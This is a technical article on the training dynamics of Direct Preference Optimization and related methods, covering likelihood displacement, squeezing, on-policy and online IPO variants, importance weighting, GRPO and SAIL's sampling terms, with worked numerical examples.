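Razin and colleagues explain why the probability of Yes can rise when a model learns to prefer No to Never by looking at how the model computes logits. Each token has a vector (its unembedding), and its logit is the dot product of this vector with the model's hidden state. Apart from a shift common to all tokens, a third token gains more the better its vector aligns with No's vector minus Never's. The subtraction removes much of what the two vectors share, perhaps including their negative meaning, and the remainder can point towards Yes.

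For longer responses, they derive the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let H(y) be the sum of the model's hidden states over the tokens of y. The score is

CHES = H(y_w)·H(y_l) − ‖H(y_w)‖²,

which is the earlier bracket with its sign reversed and hidden states in place of gradient scores. Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by CHES and trained models on subsets of 512 from five points in the ranking. The higher the score of a subset, the more its preferred responses fell, and at the low end they rose. Edit distance, an earlier candidate for explaining displacement, did not predict the drops.

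### The effect on refusals

Razin and colleagues then tried to make two chat models refuse more unsafe requests. Each model generated two responses to every prompt in SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests. A judge model ranked refusals above non-refusals, and a reward model broke ties. Since the models were already fairly safe, both responses were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts.

Training with DPO lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. The rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. Training only on pairs of two refusals lowered the refusal rate, and so did training only on pairs of two non-refusals. Each model generated its own training responses, as in the original DPO recipe, but the pairs then stayed fixed during training.

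The researchers don't claim that displacement is usually this harmful. DPO has improved many models at following instructions, so displacement may often be harmless in that setting. Maths leaves less room for error because few responses are correct, and *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which DPO tended to worsen maths and reasoning.

### Where the probability goes

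*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) finds that much of the lost probability moves to the outputs that were already most likely under the model, which it calls the squeezing effect. Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01, and a gradient step of size ε is taken to lower the log-probability of the last one. If the logits can change independently, each other token's logit rises in proportion to its probability. After normalisation, the log-probability of the first token rises by 0.17ε, while those of the second and third fall by 0.33ε and 0.44ε. The effect is strongest when the rejected output was already unlikely, which is common when another model wrote the responses.

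In a DPO pair with free logits, the upward push on the preferred response cancels this effect exactly. In a language model, it does so only up to the token where the two responses diverge. After that, the rejected response's tokens follow a different prefix, so they receive only the downward push. Shared parameters also spread the effects to other texts.

Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preference pairs from either Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data or UltraFeedback. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked the log-probabilities of many kinds of responses, including rephrasings of the preferred and rejected answers. All of these log-probabilities fell during DPO. Those of the rephrased preferred answers fell faster than those of the preferred answers themselves, and those of the rephrased rejected answers fell faster still,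 so the models were still learning the preference.

The researchers then built a sequence from the model's most probable token at each position, given the preceding tokens of the preferred answer. Its average log-probability rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs. During supervised fine-tuning, the log-probability of the preferred answer had risen only from −130 to −90. The model would not necessarily write the constructed sequence, but the rise in its log-probability shows that the predictions became much more concentrated. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this could explain why some models start repeating phrases.

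Jian and colleagues observed a similar shift on the question "11 × 12 = ?". They sampled 500 answers from a small Qwen model and trained it to prefer five correct answers to five incorrect ones. The model's most probable answer was in neither group. Training raised the probability of the correct answers and lowered that of the incorrect ones, as intended, but it also raised the probability of the omitted answer.

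Squeezing describes a single update, and its influence over a whole run is less clear. In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) separated the upward and downward halves of the DPO gradient at successive checkpoints. They measured whether each half moved the model towards the responses it would give at the end of training. For prompts like those in the training data, the upward half contributed most of this movement, and the downward half had no clear effect. For related prompts from another dataset, the upward half contributed more at first, but the downward half contributed more later. These results make it unlikely that squeezing alone determines what a DPO-trained model writes.

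### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy adds a supervised fine-tuning term, λ log π(y_w), to the objective. This contributes λ‖s(y_w)‖² to the change in the preferred response's log-probability, so a large enough λ keeps it from falling. It also makes the policy imitate the dataset's preferred responses, good or bad. In the refusal experiment, adding this term prevented the drop, but filtering the data raised refusal rates further. Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores, after adjusting for length. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but refusal rates fell again when they kept more. The filter therefore discards at least 85% of the data, and its effect on general instruction following is unknown.

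Ren and Sutherland instead fine-tune the model on both the preferred and the rejected responses before DPO. The rejected responses are then no longer unlikely, so lowering their probability during DPO causes less squeezing. Before DPO, the resulting model was slightly worse than one trained with the ordinary procedure, winning 47% of comparisons. With ChatGPT as the judge, it won 69% after four epochs of DPO and 67% after six. With Claude as the judge, it won 60% and 54%. The benefit depends considerably on the judge and on when training stops.

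Other proposals change the loss or the optimiser. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, raise the preferred response's probability by an adjustable amount, but prove that this reduces the margin. Jian and colleagues penalise the model when the gradient of the rejected response's log-probability is longer than that of the preferred one's, since the preferred response's probability can fall only in that case. They report better reasoning than with DPO, but differentiating the length of a gradient requires second derivatives, which take a lot of computation for a large model. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes squeezing to rapid movement along directions in which the loss curves sharply, and uses an optimiser that favours flatter regions.

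*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces DPO's KL divergence with one whose defining function does not reach its minimum at a policy-to-reference ratio below one. The paper proves only that this condition is necessary for resisting displacement, and its theory covers optimal solutions rather than the path that training takes. In experiments, the resulting method, SquaredPO, reduced displacement and was competitive with DPO on standard benchmarks.

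None of these changes adds information about responses outside the dataset, and neither does reweighting old pairs to imitate on-policy ones. *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (2025) argues that DPO fails to constrain the probabilities of unseen responses because it oversimplifies the regulariser. The complete regulariser also constrains those probabilities, but computing it requires summing over every possible response, so in practice the paper's method uses an approximation.

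*C2-DPO* (2025) adds constraints that prevent the probabilities of both responses from collapsing. In its experiments, raising the preferred response's probability did not always produce the best model. The best results usually came when some unseen responses gained probability. A fixed dataset contains no labels for those responses, so judging their quality requires sampling from the trained policy.

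## What changes when the pairs come from the current model

If the current policy writes both responses and the stop-gradient stays in place, the DPO loss and gradient for each pair are unchanged. Only the mix of pairs changes, which gives the average gradient a simple interpretation.

### The average gradient

Let y and y′ be two independent samples from π. Write p(y, y′) for the true chance that y beats y′, and h(y, y′) for the margin with y in the place of the preferred response. The policy's own margins imply that y wins with probability σ(h(y, y′)). Averaging over the possible labels gives the soft-label gradient

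β [p(y, y′) − σ(h(y, y′))] [s(y) − s(y′)].

Swapping y and y′ reverses the sign of both brackets and leaves the product unchanged. Both samples come from the same distribution, so the part with s(y′) contributes as much on average as the part with s(y). The expected direct term is therefore

2β E[(p(y, y′) − σ(h(y, y′))) s(y)],

where E averages over both samples. Calandriello and colleagues derive the equivalent formula for an arbitrary sampling distribution, differentiating with respect to the probabilities instead of the parameters.

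As in the theorem for a fixed dataset, averaging over y′ gives two win rates for a given y, the true one and the one that the margins imply. The opponents y′ now come from the current policy. Training pushes y up if its true win rate is higher than its implied one. With one free logit per response, the logit of y moves at a rate of 2βπ(y) times the true win rate minus the implied one.

A dataset of A-against-C comparisons could not rule out the policy with probabilities of 0.09, 0.89 and 0.02 for A, B and C, but on-policy training does. Against a response sampled from that policy, A and B each have a true win rate of 51%, but the policy's margins imply 14% for A and 55% for B, so the next update raises A's logit and lowers B's.

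If the Bradley-Terry model holds, the gap is zero for every response at the optimal policy π⋆, so π⋆ is a stationary point of on-policy DPO, as it is of offline DPO. With free logits and no response at zero probability, it is the only stationary point. The source of the pairs then affects the path and speed of training but not the final policy. If the policy cannot represent π⋆, the final policy depends on which pairs it sees. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) constructs such a case, in which the policy has a single parameter between −4 and 4. Offline DPO stops between 0 and 2, while on-policy DPO runs to the boundary at 4 and achieves a higher true reward. The example proves that this can happen but gives little indication of how often it does.

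### The first update is a policy gradient

At the reference policy, every margin is zero and every implied chance is one half. The constant ½ multiplies the average score, which is zero, so it drops out and the direct term becomes

2β Σ π(y) w(y) s(y),

where w(y) is the true win rate of y against the current policy. This is 2β times the gradient of the policy's win rate against a frozen copy of itself. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* notes that DPO has no guarantee linking a lower loss to a higher expected reward. The first on-policy update does have a guarantee of a related kind: averaged over all possible samples, a small enough step cannot lower the win rate against the starting model.

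In the A, B, C example, the policy starts out uniform. A draws with itself and with B and beats C 82% of the time, so its win rate is (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.818)/3 = 0.606. B's is the same, and C's is 0.288. With β = 1, the gradients for the three logits are

⅔ × (0.106, 0.106, −0.212) = (0.071, 0.071, −0.141).

Suppose later updates bring the policy's probabilities to 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20. A's true win rate is then 0.564, lower than at the start because it faces better responses on average. The margins imply a win rate of 0.533, so the gap has shrunk from 0.106 to 0.030. The gap disappears when the probabilities reach 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10.

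The same formula shows that on-policy DPO is close to ordinary RLHF when rewards and margins differ little between responses. The sigmoid is then nearly a straight line with a slope of ¼, and the direct term is approximately β/2 times the gradient of J. At the uniform start, this approximation gives A's logit a gradient of 0.084, while the exact value is 0.071. The exact value is lower because the sigmoid flattens, so a large reward gap has less effect than it does in J.

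Some versions of the loop copy the current policy into the reference before every update. This makes all margins zero, so each step follows the plain win-rate gradient, with no pull towards the original model. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* analyses online DPO in this form.

### Preferred and rejected scores cancel

Labelling a pair only decides which response goes first. The two responses are still independent samples from π, so their scores average to zero, and therefore

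E[s(y_w)] = −E[s(y_l)].

This holds for any labeller, however noisy or biased. At the uniform start, A, B and C are preferred with frequencies of 0.404, 0.404 and 0.192, and rejected with frequencies of 0.263, 0.263 and 0.475. Subtracting the policy's probabilities from these gives average scores of (0.07, 0.07, −0.14) for the preferred responses and (−0.07, −0.07, 0.14) for the rejected ones.

If those pairs remain a fixed dataset while the policy moves to π⋆, the frequencies stay the same, but the probabilities to subtract become 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10. The average scores are then (−0.05, −0.05, 0.09) for the preferred responses and (−0.19, −0.19, 0.37) for the rejected ones, so the two averages no longer cancel.

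The difference matters for anything that uses unweighted scores, such as the supervised fine-tuning term that some developers add to DPO. On the stale dataset, this term would push a policy at π⋆ back towards C, the worst response, because C makes up 19% of the old winners but only 10% of the policy's current responses. With fresh pairs, the average score of the winners is always twice the gradient of the policy's win rate against a frozen copy of itself, so the added term improves that win rate.

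At the first update, the factor σ(−h) is one half for every pair, so raising the log-probability of the preferred responses and lowering that of the rejected ones move the parameters, on average, in the same direction. A small step along the average gradient then cannot reduce the average log-probability of the preferred responses, even if all responses share parameters. Likelihood displacement can still occur because a batch of a few dozen pairs gives only a rough estimate of the average gradient, and because the factor varies between pairs from the second update onwards.

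### Online IPO and the preference game

Calandriello and colleagues applied the same change to IPO. Up to a constant factor, the result is the DPO direct term with σ(h) replaced by ½ + h. Because h is a plain difference between two log-ratios, averaging over opponents removes the opponent's part, and the expected update follows

Σ π(y) [w(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y))] s(y).

This is the gradient of the policy's win rate against a frozen copy of itself, minus β times its KL divergence from the reference policy. Calandriello and colleagues identify it as self-play in a two-player game, where the policy takes a gradient step to improve its payoff against a copy of itself. Each player chooses a policy, and its payoff is the probability that its response beats the other's, minus a KL penalty for its own policy, plus the penalty for its opponent's.

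Online IPO is stationary when

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) e^(w(y)/β).

The policy appears on both sides because w(y) is the win rate against π. A policy that satisfies this condition is the best reply to itself, so neither player can gain by switching policies, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium.

The equilibrium is most useful when preferences are circular. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 80% of the time. No set of rewards can produce this pattern. Suppose also that the reference policy is uniform, β is 0.1, and a fixed dataset is 60% C, 20% A and 20% B. Offline IPO favours responses that beat those in the dataset, so it puts 72% of the probability on B. A policy that always answers A beats the resulting policy 65% of the time. Online IPO's equilibrium is the uniform policy, against which every response wins half the time.

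For DPO, the opponents do not average out, because the sigmoid is curved. Calandriello and colleagues prove that with two responses, the equilibrium is a stationary point of online DPO only if each response wins half the time. If one response wins 80% of comparisons, the reference policy is uniform and β = 1, the equilibrium gives that response a probability of 0.57, while online DPO gives it 0.80. Online DPO is still consistent under the Bradley-Terry model, but its target is the RLHF optimum rather than this equilibrium.

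Nash-MD-PG, an earlier algorithm for finding such equilibria, updates on only one of its two samples and uses the other as the opponent. In self-play, updating on both gives the same average direction. Calandriello and colleagues state a condition under which it also lowers the variance. The condition is stricter than necessary, because averaging two equally variable estimates never raises the variance. When the condition holds, the variance falls by at least half.

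### Sampling from a mixture

Nash-MD-PG draws its opponent's response from a mixture of the policy and the reference policy, proportional to π^(1−m) π_ref^m. Calandriello and colleagues' IPO-MD draws both responses from this mixture. At m = 0 it is online IPO, and at m = 1 it trains the policy to beat the frozen reference policy. For values of m in between, training converges to the best reply to the mixture, and the mixture is the Nash equilibrium of a game with a stronger KL penalty, β/(1 − m). The value that worked best in their experiment, m = 0.125, raises the penalty by 14%. The implementation approximates the mixture token by token, as Shi and colleagues' sampler does.

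The paper's formula for the IPO-MD gradient is missing a term. The proof drops it by treating the policy's average score as zero under the mixture, which is generally true only for samples from the policy. In the A, B, C example, with the policy at π⋆ and m = 0.5, the average score under the mixture is (−0.05, −0.05, 0.09). The error does not affect the algorithm, which differentiates the loss on sampled pairs and so includes the missing term automatically. The stated stationary point is also correct.

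Calandriello and colleagues compared online versions of these methods on summarising news articles. Their policy was a 770-million-parameter T5 model that they had already fine-tuned to summarise. They trained a 3-billion-parameter preference model on about 93,000 human comparisons of Reddit post summaries, then used it to produce soft labels for two fresh summaries per article. To judge the results, they used PaLM 2, a Google language model. They trained each method for up to 30,000 steps with 32 articles per batch and repeated the best configuration with three random seeds.

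Online IPO beat online DPO in 60.8% of comparisons, Nash-MD-PG in 62.1% and a regularised policy gradient in 79.1%. It also won 51.5% of comparisons with IPO-MD, but that margin was within the variation between seeds. The best β was 1 for IPO and 5 for DPO, which is consistent with IPO regularising more strongly at the same β. The two methods performed similarly when β was small. The policy-gradient result is less reliable because the researchers used that method's checkpoint at 10,000 steps, but picked the best of many checkpoints for the other methods.

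The 2024 experiment used one task and a model far smaller than current ones. It supports the claim that online IPO can work well, but it is too narrow to show whether IPO is better than DPO for a general chat model.

### Reweighting old pairs

If the sampling distribution is what matters, a developer could try to imitate it with old data. Suppose a model μ generated both responses in each pair. Importance weighting multiplies the pair's gradient by

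π(y_w) π(y_l) / (μ(y_w) μ(y_l)),

which gives the on-policy direct term exactly on average, as long as μ can generate everything that π can.

The weights can be so large that a few pairs determine the whole update. Suppose the reference policy had written the four responses in the earlier example. The current policy's log-ratios for responses 1 and 4 are 3 and 5, so their pair has a weight of e⁸, or about 3,000. Responses 2 and 3 have log-ratios of −1 and 1, so their pair has a weight of 1.

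*WPO* (Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) approximates this scheme by multiplying each dataset pair's DPO loss by π(y_w)π(y_l) and treating this weight as a constant when differentiating. The weight is proportional to how often the pair would turn up if we drew endless pairs from the current policy and kept only those already labelled in the dataset. For a list of distinct pairs, this reproduces the on-policy gradient restricted to the list. As an estimate of the full on-policy average, it gives too much weight to responses that μ favours, because it doesn't divide by μ.

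In practice, the method replaces each response's probability with the geometric mean of its token probabilities. This prevents extreme weights but also removes most of the contrast between them. If each of the four responses had 100 tokens, the raw product for responses 1 and 4 would be about 1,100 times that for responses 2 and 3. With the geometric means, the weights are 0.44 and 0.41. The method can therefore separate likely from unlikely text under the policy, but its weights barely reflect the smaller shifts in probability that training produces.

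The policy is also more confident on some prompts than on others, which would give its own samples unequal weights. To correct for this, Zhou and colleagues divide each token's probability by the average probability of a token sampled from the policy at that position. If the possible tokens have probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, this average is 0.60² + 0.30² + 0.10² = 0.46.

Zhou and colleagues first tested weighted DPO on UltraFeedback pairs from other models, with five random seeds. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 33.8%, against 28.2% with ordinary DPO, and Mistral 7B's was 24.4%, against 20.6%. Scores on MT-bench, a set of multi-turn questions, hardly changed. They then built new pairs by sampling five responses to each prompt from the fine-tuned starting model, adding one from GPT-4 Turbo, and having GPT-4 Turbo grade them. With these pairs,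 ordinary DPO reached 44.2% for Llama and 37.9% for Mistral, well above weighted DPO on the old pairs, and weighting added another 1.6 and 4.1 points. The new pairs also had a stronger grader and a GPT-4 Turbo response to learn from, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of their source. Zhou and colleagues also report that it mattered more for the rejected responses to be on-policy than for the preferred ones.

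### The relation to GRPO

Once the policy generates its own pairs, DPO resembles the reinforcement learning methods it was meant to replace. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method for training models to reason, samples K responses to a prompt and gives each a reward. It subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation to get the response's advantage. It then weights the gradient of each response's log-probability by that advantage.

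If rewards are 1 for correct answers and 0 for incorrect ones, and the group has m correct and n incorrect answers, the advantages are √(n/m) and −√(m/n). Leaving out clipping (a limit on how far reused samples can move the policy), the gradient is

(√(mn)/K) × (average score of correct answers − average score of incorrect answers).

This equals a positive factor times the average of s(y⁺) − s(y⁻) over all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. With 4 correct answers out of 16, there are 48 such pairs and the factor is 0.43. If all the answers are correct or all are incorrect, the gradient is zero. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) and *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) both derive this form. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* concludes that GRPO and DPO are equivalent up to positive weights on the pairs, while *When Right Meets Wrong* describes GRPO as an implicit contrast between right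 and wrong answers.

This equivalence is fairly weak, because different positive weights can change the direction of the combined gradient and the point where training stops. DPO's weight on a pair shrinks as the margin grows, whereas GRPO's weight depends only on how many answers in the group are correct. In GRPO, any pull towards the reference policy therefore has to come from a separate, optional KL term.

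GRPO matches DPO most closely with groups of two, which Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025) study as "2-GRPO" in *It Takes Two*. When one answer is right and the other wrong, the unclipped GRPO update for whole responses is ½[s(y⁺) − s(y⁻)]. At the reference policy, the DPO update for the same pair is β times this. On average, 2-GRPO follows the gradient of the success rate P. With large groups, GRPO follows the same gradient divided by √(P(1 − P)), which scales up the gradient 1.7 times as much for a prompt with a 10% success rate as for one with a 50% rate. Wu and colleagues consider it an open question whether this scaling helps.

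In experiments on maths problems with three models of 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, training with groups of 2 responses reached 98.1% of the average performance of groups of 16, with an eighth of the generated responses and 21% of the training time. Some losses were larger. After training on one of the two problem sets, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 64.8% on AMC 2023, a school competition, with groups of 2 and 69.7% with groups of 16. Small groups also waste more samples as the policy improves, because two correct answers provide no contrast. The analysis covers only right-or-wrong rewards.

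Wu and colleagues attribute GRPO's low variance to a positive correlation between the scores of correct and incorrect answers to the same prompt. This is doubtful, because separate samples are independent once the prompt is fixed, so their scores can be correlated only through differences between prompts. The experiment better supports the narrower claim that large groups are often unnecessary.

Wang and colleagues also found that in GRPO runs, the upward half of the update moved the model towards its eventual responses and the downward half partly offset this. Because the scores cancel, both halves would point the same way on average for a single prompt with right-or-wrong rewards and fresh, unclipped, whole-response updates. The opposition must therefore come from something this case omits, such as graded rewards, clipping, averaging over response length, or the mix of prompts.

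With graded rewards, the comparison depends on the loss. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* trains the policy's implicit rewards to match the differences between a reward model's scores. With a squared loss on fresh samples, this is exactly REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), a policy-gradient method that compares each response with the average of the others in its group. Using softmax probabilities instead of squares gives a different method, which reduces to DPO with soft labels when there are two responses. The table shows the weights each method puts on the scores of the four responses from the earlier example, omitting overall constants and GRPO's optional KL term.

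| Response | Reward | DPO, best against worst | Softmax version | RLOO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 0.55 | 0.29 | 1.40 | 1.28 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0 | −0.05 | 0.07 | −0.06 |
| 4 | −0.7 | −0.55 | −0.28 | −2.20 | −1.51 |

The weights in the DPO and softmax columns never exceed 1 in size, while those of RLOO grow in proportion to the rewards. This may explain NVIDIA's results from training Llama 3 models with four fresh responses per prompt, using the same reward model for training and evaluation. The 70-billion-parameter model won 85.7% of comparisons with its starting point under the softmax loss and 78.5% under RLOO. The 8-billion-parameter model did about equally well under both, at 78.6% and 77.9%. Under the softmax loss, the reward rose faster and the KL divergence more slowly than under RLOO, which became unstable partway through training.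 NVIDIA ran each method only once on the larger model, so the size of the gap between its two win rates is uncertain.

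## The extra likelihood terms that appear when the sampling is differentiated

An on-policy update changes the average of F by changing both F for each pair and how often the policy generates that pair. With the stop-gradient, the gradient accounts only for the change in F. Differentiating the sampling as well adds terms that raise or lower the likelihood of both responses in a pair. *SAIL* (Ding, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) argues that online training should include these terms, starting from the way RLHF collects its data.

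### A reward fitted to data that it generates

When developers repeat RLHF, each reward model determines the next policy, which generates the responses used to fit the next reward model. In *PARL*, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) express this loop as a bilevel problem, with one optimisation inside another. The lower level finds the best policy for a given reward, and the upper level chooses the reward that best explains the labels on pairs generated by that policy. They argue that ordinary RLHF fits the reward to an incorrect objective because it treats the pairs as independent of the reward.

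Solving the bilevel problem directly takes a lot of computation. A small change in the reward changes the optimal policy, which changes the data, so the upper-level gradient depends on the derivative of the optimal policy's parameters with respect to the reward's parameters. Chakraborty and colleagues get this derivative (the hypergradient) by differentiating the condition that the lower-level gradient is zero. The result contains the inverse of a matrix of second derivatives, which for a policy with 8 billion parameters would have 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries. The method also requires the lower level to have a single optimum. They tested it on simulated robots, using approximations that Ding and colleagues warn can be arbitrarily bad.

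Ding and colleagues avoid the hypergradient with the same substitution used to derive DPO. Under the KL penalty, every reward has exactly one optimal policy, and that policy determines the reward up to a constant. Choosing a reward is therefore equivalent to choosing a policy, so the bilevel problem reduces to maximising the average of F over pairs that the policy itself generates. This substitution isn't available for general bilevel problems, and *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (2026) still derives a hypergradient for them.

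### The product rule

Write G for the average of F when both responses come from the current policy and a labeller with fixed preferences orders them. The probability of drawing a particular pair is π(y₁)π(y₂), whose gradient is π(y₁)π(y₂)[s(y₁) + s(y₂)]. The labeller's probabilities do not depend on the policy's parameters, so they contribute nothing, and the product rule gives

∇G = E[∇F] + E[F (s(y_w) + s(y_l))].

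The first average is the direct term, and the second contains the sampling terms. If the policy also supplies the labels, a label term appears.

The 2024 text of *SAIL* prints the score of y_w twice in the formula for the sampling terms and omits that of y_l. A separate account by Agrawal, one of the co-authors, also titled *SAIL*, prints both scores correctly. In the A, B, C example at the uniform reference with β = 1, the direct term is (0.07, 0.07, −0.14). Implementing the formula as misprinted would add (−0.10, −0.10, 0.20), which is −2 ln 2 times the average score of the preferred responses. The total would raise C, the worst response.

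Other objectives have the same structure. *HAEPO* (2025) keeps both parts of the product rule when it differentiates an objective whose weights and samples both depend on the policy. For a KL divergence, only the sampling part contributes to the average gradient. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) derives this for KL(π ‖ q), where q is a teacher model, by showing that differentiating the logarithm leaves a constant times the score, which averages to zero. A stop-gradient on the samples would therefore remove the whole average gradient of the RLHF objective J, whereas in DPO it would leave the direct term, which already depends on the preference labels.

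A trainer can also obtain the full gradient by multiplying F by an importance ratio, which is π(y_w)π(y_l) divided by a frozen copy of the same product. The ratio equals one, but its gradient supplies the sampling terms. Weighted DPO, as Zhou and colleagues define it, treats its weights as constants, so it lacks these terms.

The extra terms also depend on where the ratio appears in the loss. *Proximal Preference Optimization* (2026) puts a ratio between the current policy and a recent snapshot inside the margin, separately for each response. This adds score terms with opposite signs for the two responses, whereas the sampling terms share one sign. The paper states that the gradient reduces exactly to DPO's when the current policy equals the snapshot, but its formula supports this only if the snapshot is also the reference policy. Otherwise each score keeps a factor of 1 + log(π/π_ref), which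 would give responses 1 and 4 in the earlier table relative weights of 4 and −6 instead of 1 and −1.

### Signs and baselines

F is always negative, so a raw sample of the sampling terms pushes the likelihood of both responses down. With β = 0.1 and h = 0, F is −0.69 and the direct term puts weights of +0.05 and −0.05 on the two scores. The total weights are −0.64 for the preferred response and −0.74 for the rejected one.

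This downward push is mostly noise. With fresh pairs, the average scores of the preferred and rejected responses cancel, so subtracting any constant b from F leaves the average gradient unchanged:

E[F (s(y_w) + s(y_l))] = E[(F − b)(s(y_w) + s(y_l))].

Such a constant is called a baseline. It can differ between prompts, since the identity holds for each prompt separately, and the average of F for the prompt is a natural choice. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) uses the corresponding lemma for single tokens, which removes terms that do not depend on the token being chosen.

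At the reference policy, every margin is zero and F is −ln 2 for every pair. Because F is constant, the sampling terms average to zero and the full gradient equals the direct term. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* describes a version of online DPO that copies the current policy into the reference before each update. If every pair is fresh, the average update in that version is therefore the same with or without the sampling terms.

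Without a baseline, however, the sampling terms remain noisy. The sum and the difference of two independent scores have the same root-mean-square size, so at β = 0.1 the raw sampling terms are about 14 times as large as the direct term for a typical pair (0.69 against 0.05). Averaging their noise down to the level of the direct term's noise would take about 190 times as many pairs. Subtracting a baseline of −ln 2 removes the sampling terms' noise completely at the reference.

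Later in training, F varies between pairs. The table gives the total weights on the two scores for three margins, with β = 0.1 and an average F of −ln 2.

| Margin h | F | Direct term only (y_w, y_l) | Full gradient, no baseline | Full gradient, with baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.13 | +0.01, −0.01 | −0.12, −0.14 | +0.58, +0.55 |
| 0 | −0.69 | +0.05, −0.05 | −0.64, −0.74 | +0.05, −0.05 |
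| −2 | −2.13 | +0.09, −0.09 | −2.04, −2.22 | −1.35, −1.52 |

Once the baseline is in place, the extra terms raise the likelihood of both responses, including the rejected one, when the policy already orders the pair correctly by a wide margin, and lower both, including the preferred one, when it orders the pair wrongly. The direct term, by contrast, raises the preferred response most when the policy underrates it most.

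The baseline is harmless only if the samples come from the current policy. Suppose the policy in the A, B, C example has reached π⋆, but the pairs are stale samples from the uniform reference. The average score is then (−0.12, −0.12, 0.23) instead of zero, so a constant F of −0.69 would change C's logit by −0.32. With fresh pairs, the sampling terms change it by +0.03. If a trainer reuses pairs or samples at a low temperature, the constant part of F, which should have no effect, can give the sampling terms the wrong sign.

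### Do the terms concentrate probability on preferred responses?

Ding and colleagues call F an implicit reward, and their gradient resembles a policy gradient with F in place of the reward. A policy gradient concentrates probability on responses with high rewards. The sampling terms don't favour preferred responses in the same way, because F belongs to a pair of responses and both get the same credit.

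For one response y, let f(y) be the average of F over all comparisons that include y, whether it wins or loses. With one free logit per response, the sampling terms move the logit of y at a rate of

2π(y)[f(y) − G].

A response gains if its comparisons have a higher F than average. This says nothing about whether it wins them.

The numbers below are calculated from these formulas, not taken from a published experiment. In the A, B, C example, the optimal policy π⋆ has probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, and the direct term is zero. When A is compared with A or B, both sides are equally likely to win, and the average F is −0.69. When A or B is compared with C, the average F is −0.47, because the result is easier to predict. A is compared with A or B 90% of the time, so f(A) = 0.9 × (−0.69) + 0.1 × (−0.47) = −0.67, and f(B) is the same. C is also compared with A or B 90% of the time, so f(C)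 = −0.50. The sampling terms for A, B and C are (−0.016, −0.016, 0.032), which raise the probability of C, the worst response.

From the uniform start, exact gradient ascent on G ends at about 0.41, 0.41 and 0.18 instead of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10.

The same thing happens with two responses. Suppose the first wins 80% of comparisons, β is 1 and the reference is uniform, and let q be the policy's probability for the first response. Then

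G = −ln 2 + 2q(1 − q)[ln 2 + 0.8 ln q + 0.2 ln(1 − q)].

The factor 2q(1 − q) is the chance that the two samples differ, and the bracket is the improvement in F over a coin toss when they do. The stop-gradient update maximises only the bracket and settles at q = 0.80. The full objective also depends on how often the samples differ. They differ most often at q = 0.50, so the full objective peaks lower, at q = 0.72. The sampling terms push against the preferred response at every q below about 0.96, except at q = 0.50, where they vanish.

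The conflict is much larger at the values of β that developers use. Ding and colleagues give the sampling terms a coefficient below one in their experiments, so the table also shows where training settles if those terms are multiplied by 0.3.

| β | First response wins | Stop-gradient | Sampling terms × 0.3 | Full objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 100% | heads for 1 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
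| 0.1 | 80% | 0.999999 | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| 0.1 | 100% | heads for 1 | 0.96 | 0.82 |

In the second row, the sampling terms stop the runaway growth that a fully consistent labeller causes in DPO. In the third row, they prevent the policy from reaching the RLHF optimum, and J falls from 1.32 to 1.11.

An approximation for small β explains why the last column hardly depends on the labeller. If w(y) is the true win rate of y against the current policy, then

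G ≈ −ln 2 + 2β Cov(w(y), log(π(y)/π_ref(y))),

where the covariance is over the policy's own responses. G is high when the policy has raised its better responses and lowered its worse ones, provided that it still generates both. If it always gives the same answer, nothing varies, the covariance is zero and G returns to −ln 2, its value at the reference. A policy that has collapsed onto the best possible response scores no better on G than one that has not started training. With two responses and a uniform reference, the covariance is proportional to q(1 − q) ln(q/(1 − q)), which peaks at q = 0.82.

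The full objective can still favour a policy that loses some of the good responses. In the A, B, C example, a policy that has almost eliminated A and puts 0.73 on B and 0.27 on C has a G of −0.615. This is higher than the −0.654 of π⋆ and the −0.640 of the peak that training reaches from the uniform start. Removing A gets rid of the coin tosses between A and B and leaves more comparisons between B and C, which are easier to predict. In contrast, J is 1.20 for π⋆, 1.00 for the untrained reference and 0.58 for the policy without A. Exact gradients from the uniform start do not lead to this policy because they treat A and B alike, but G contains no penalty that would rule it out.

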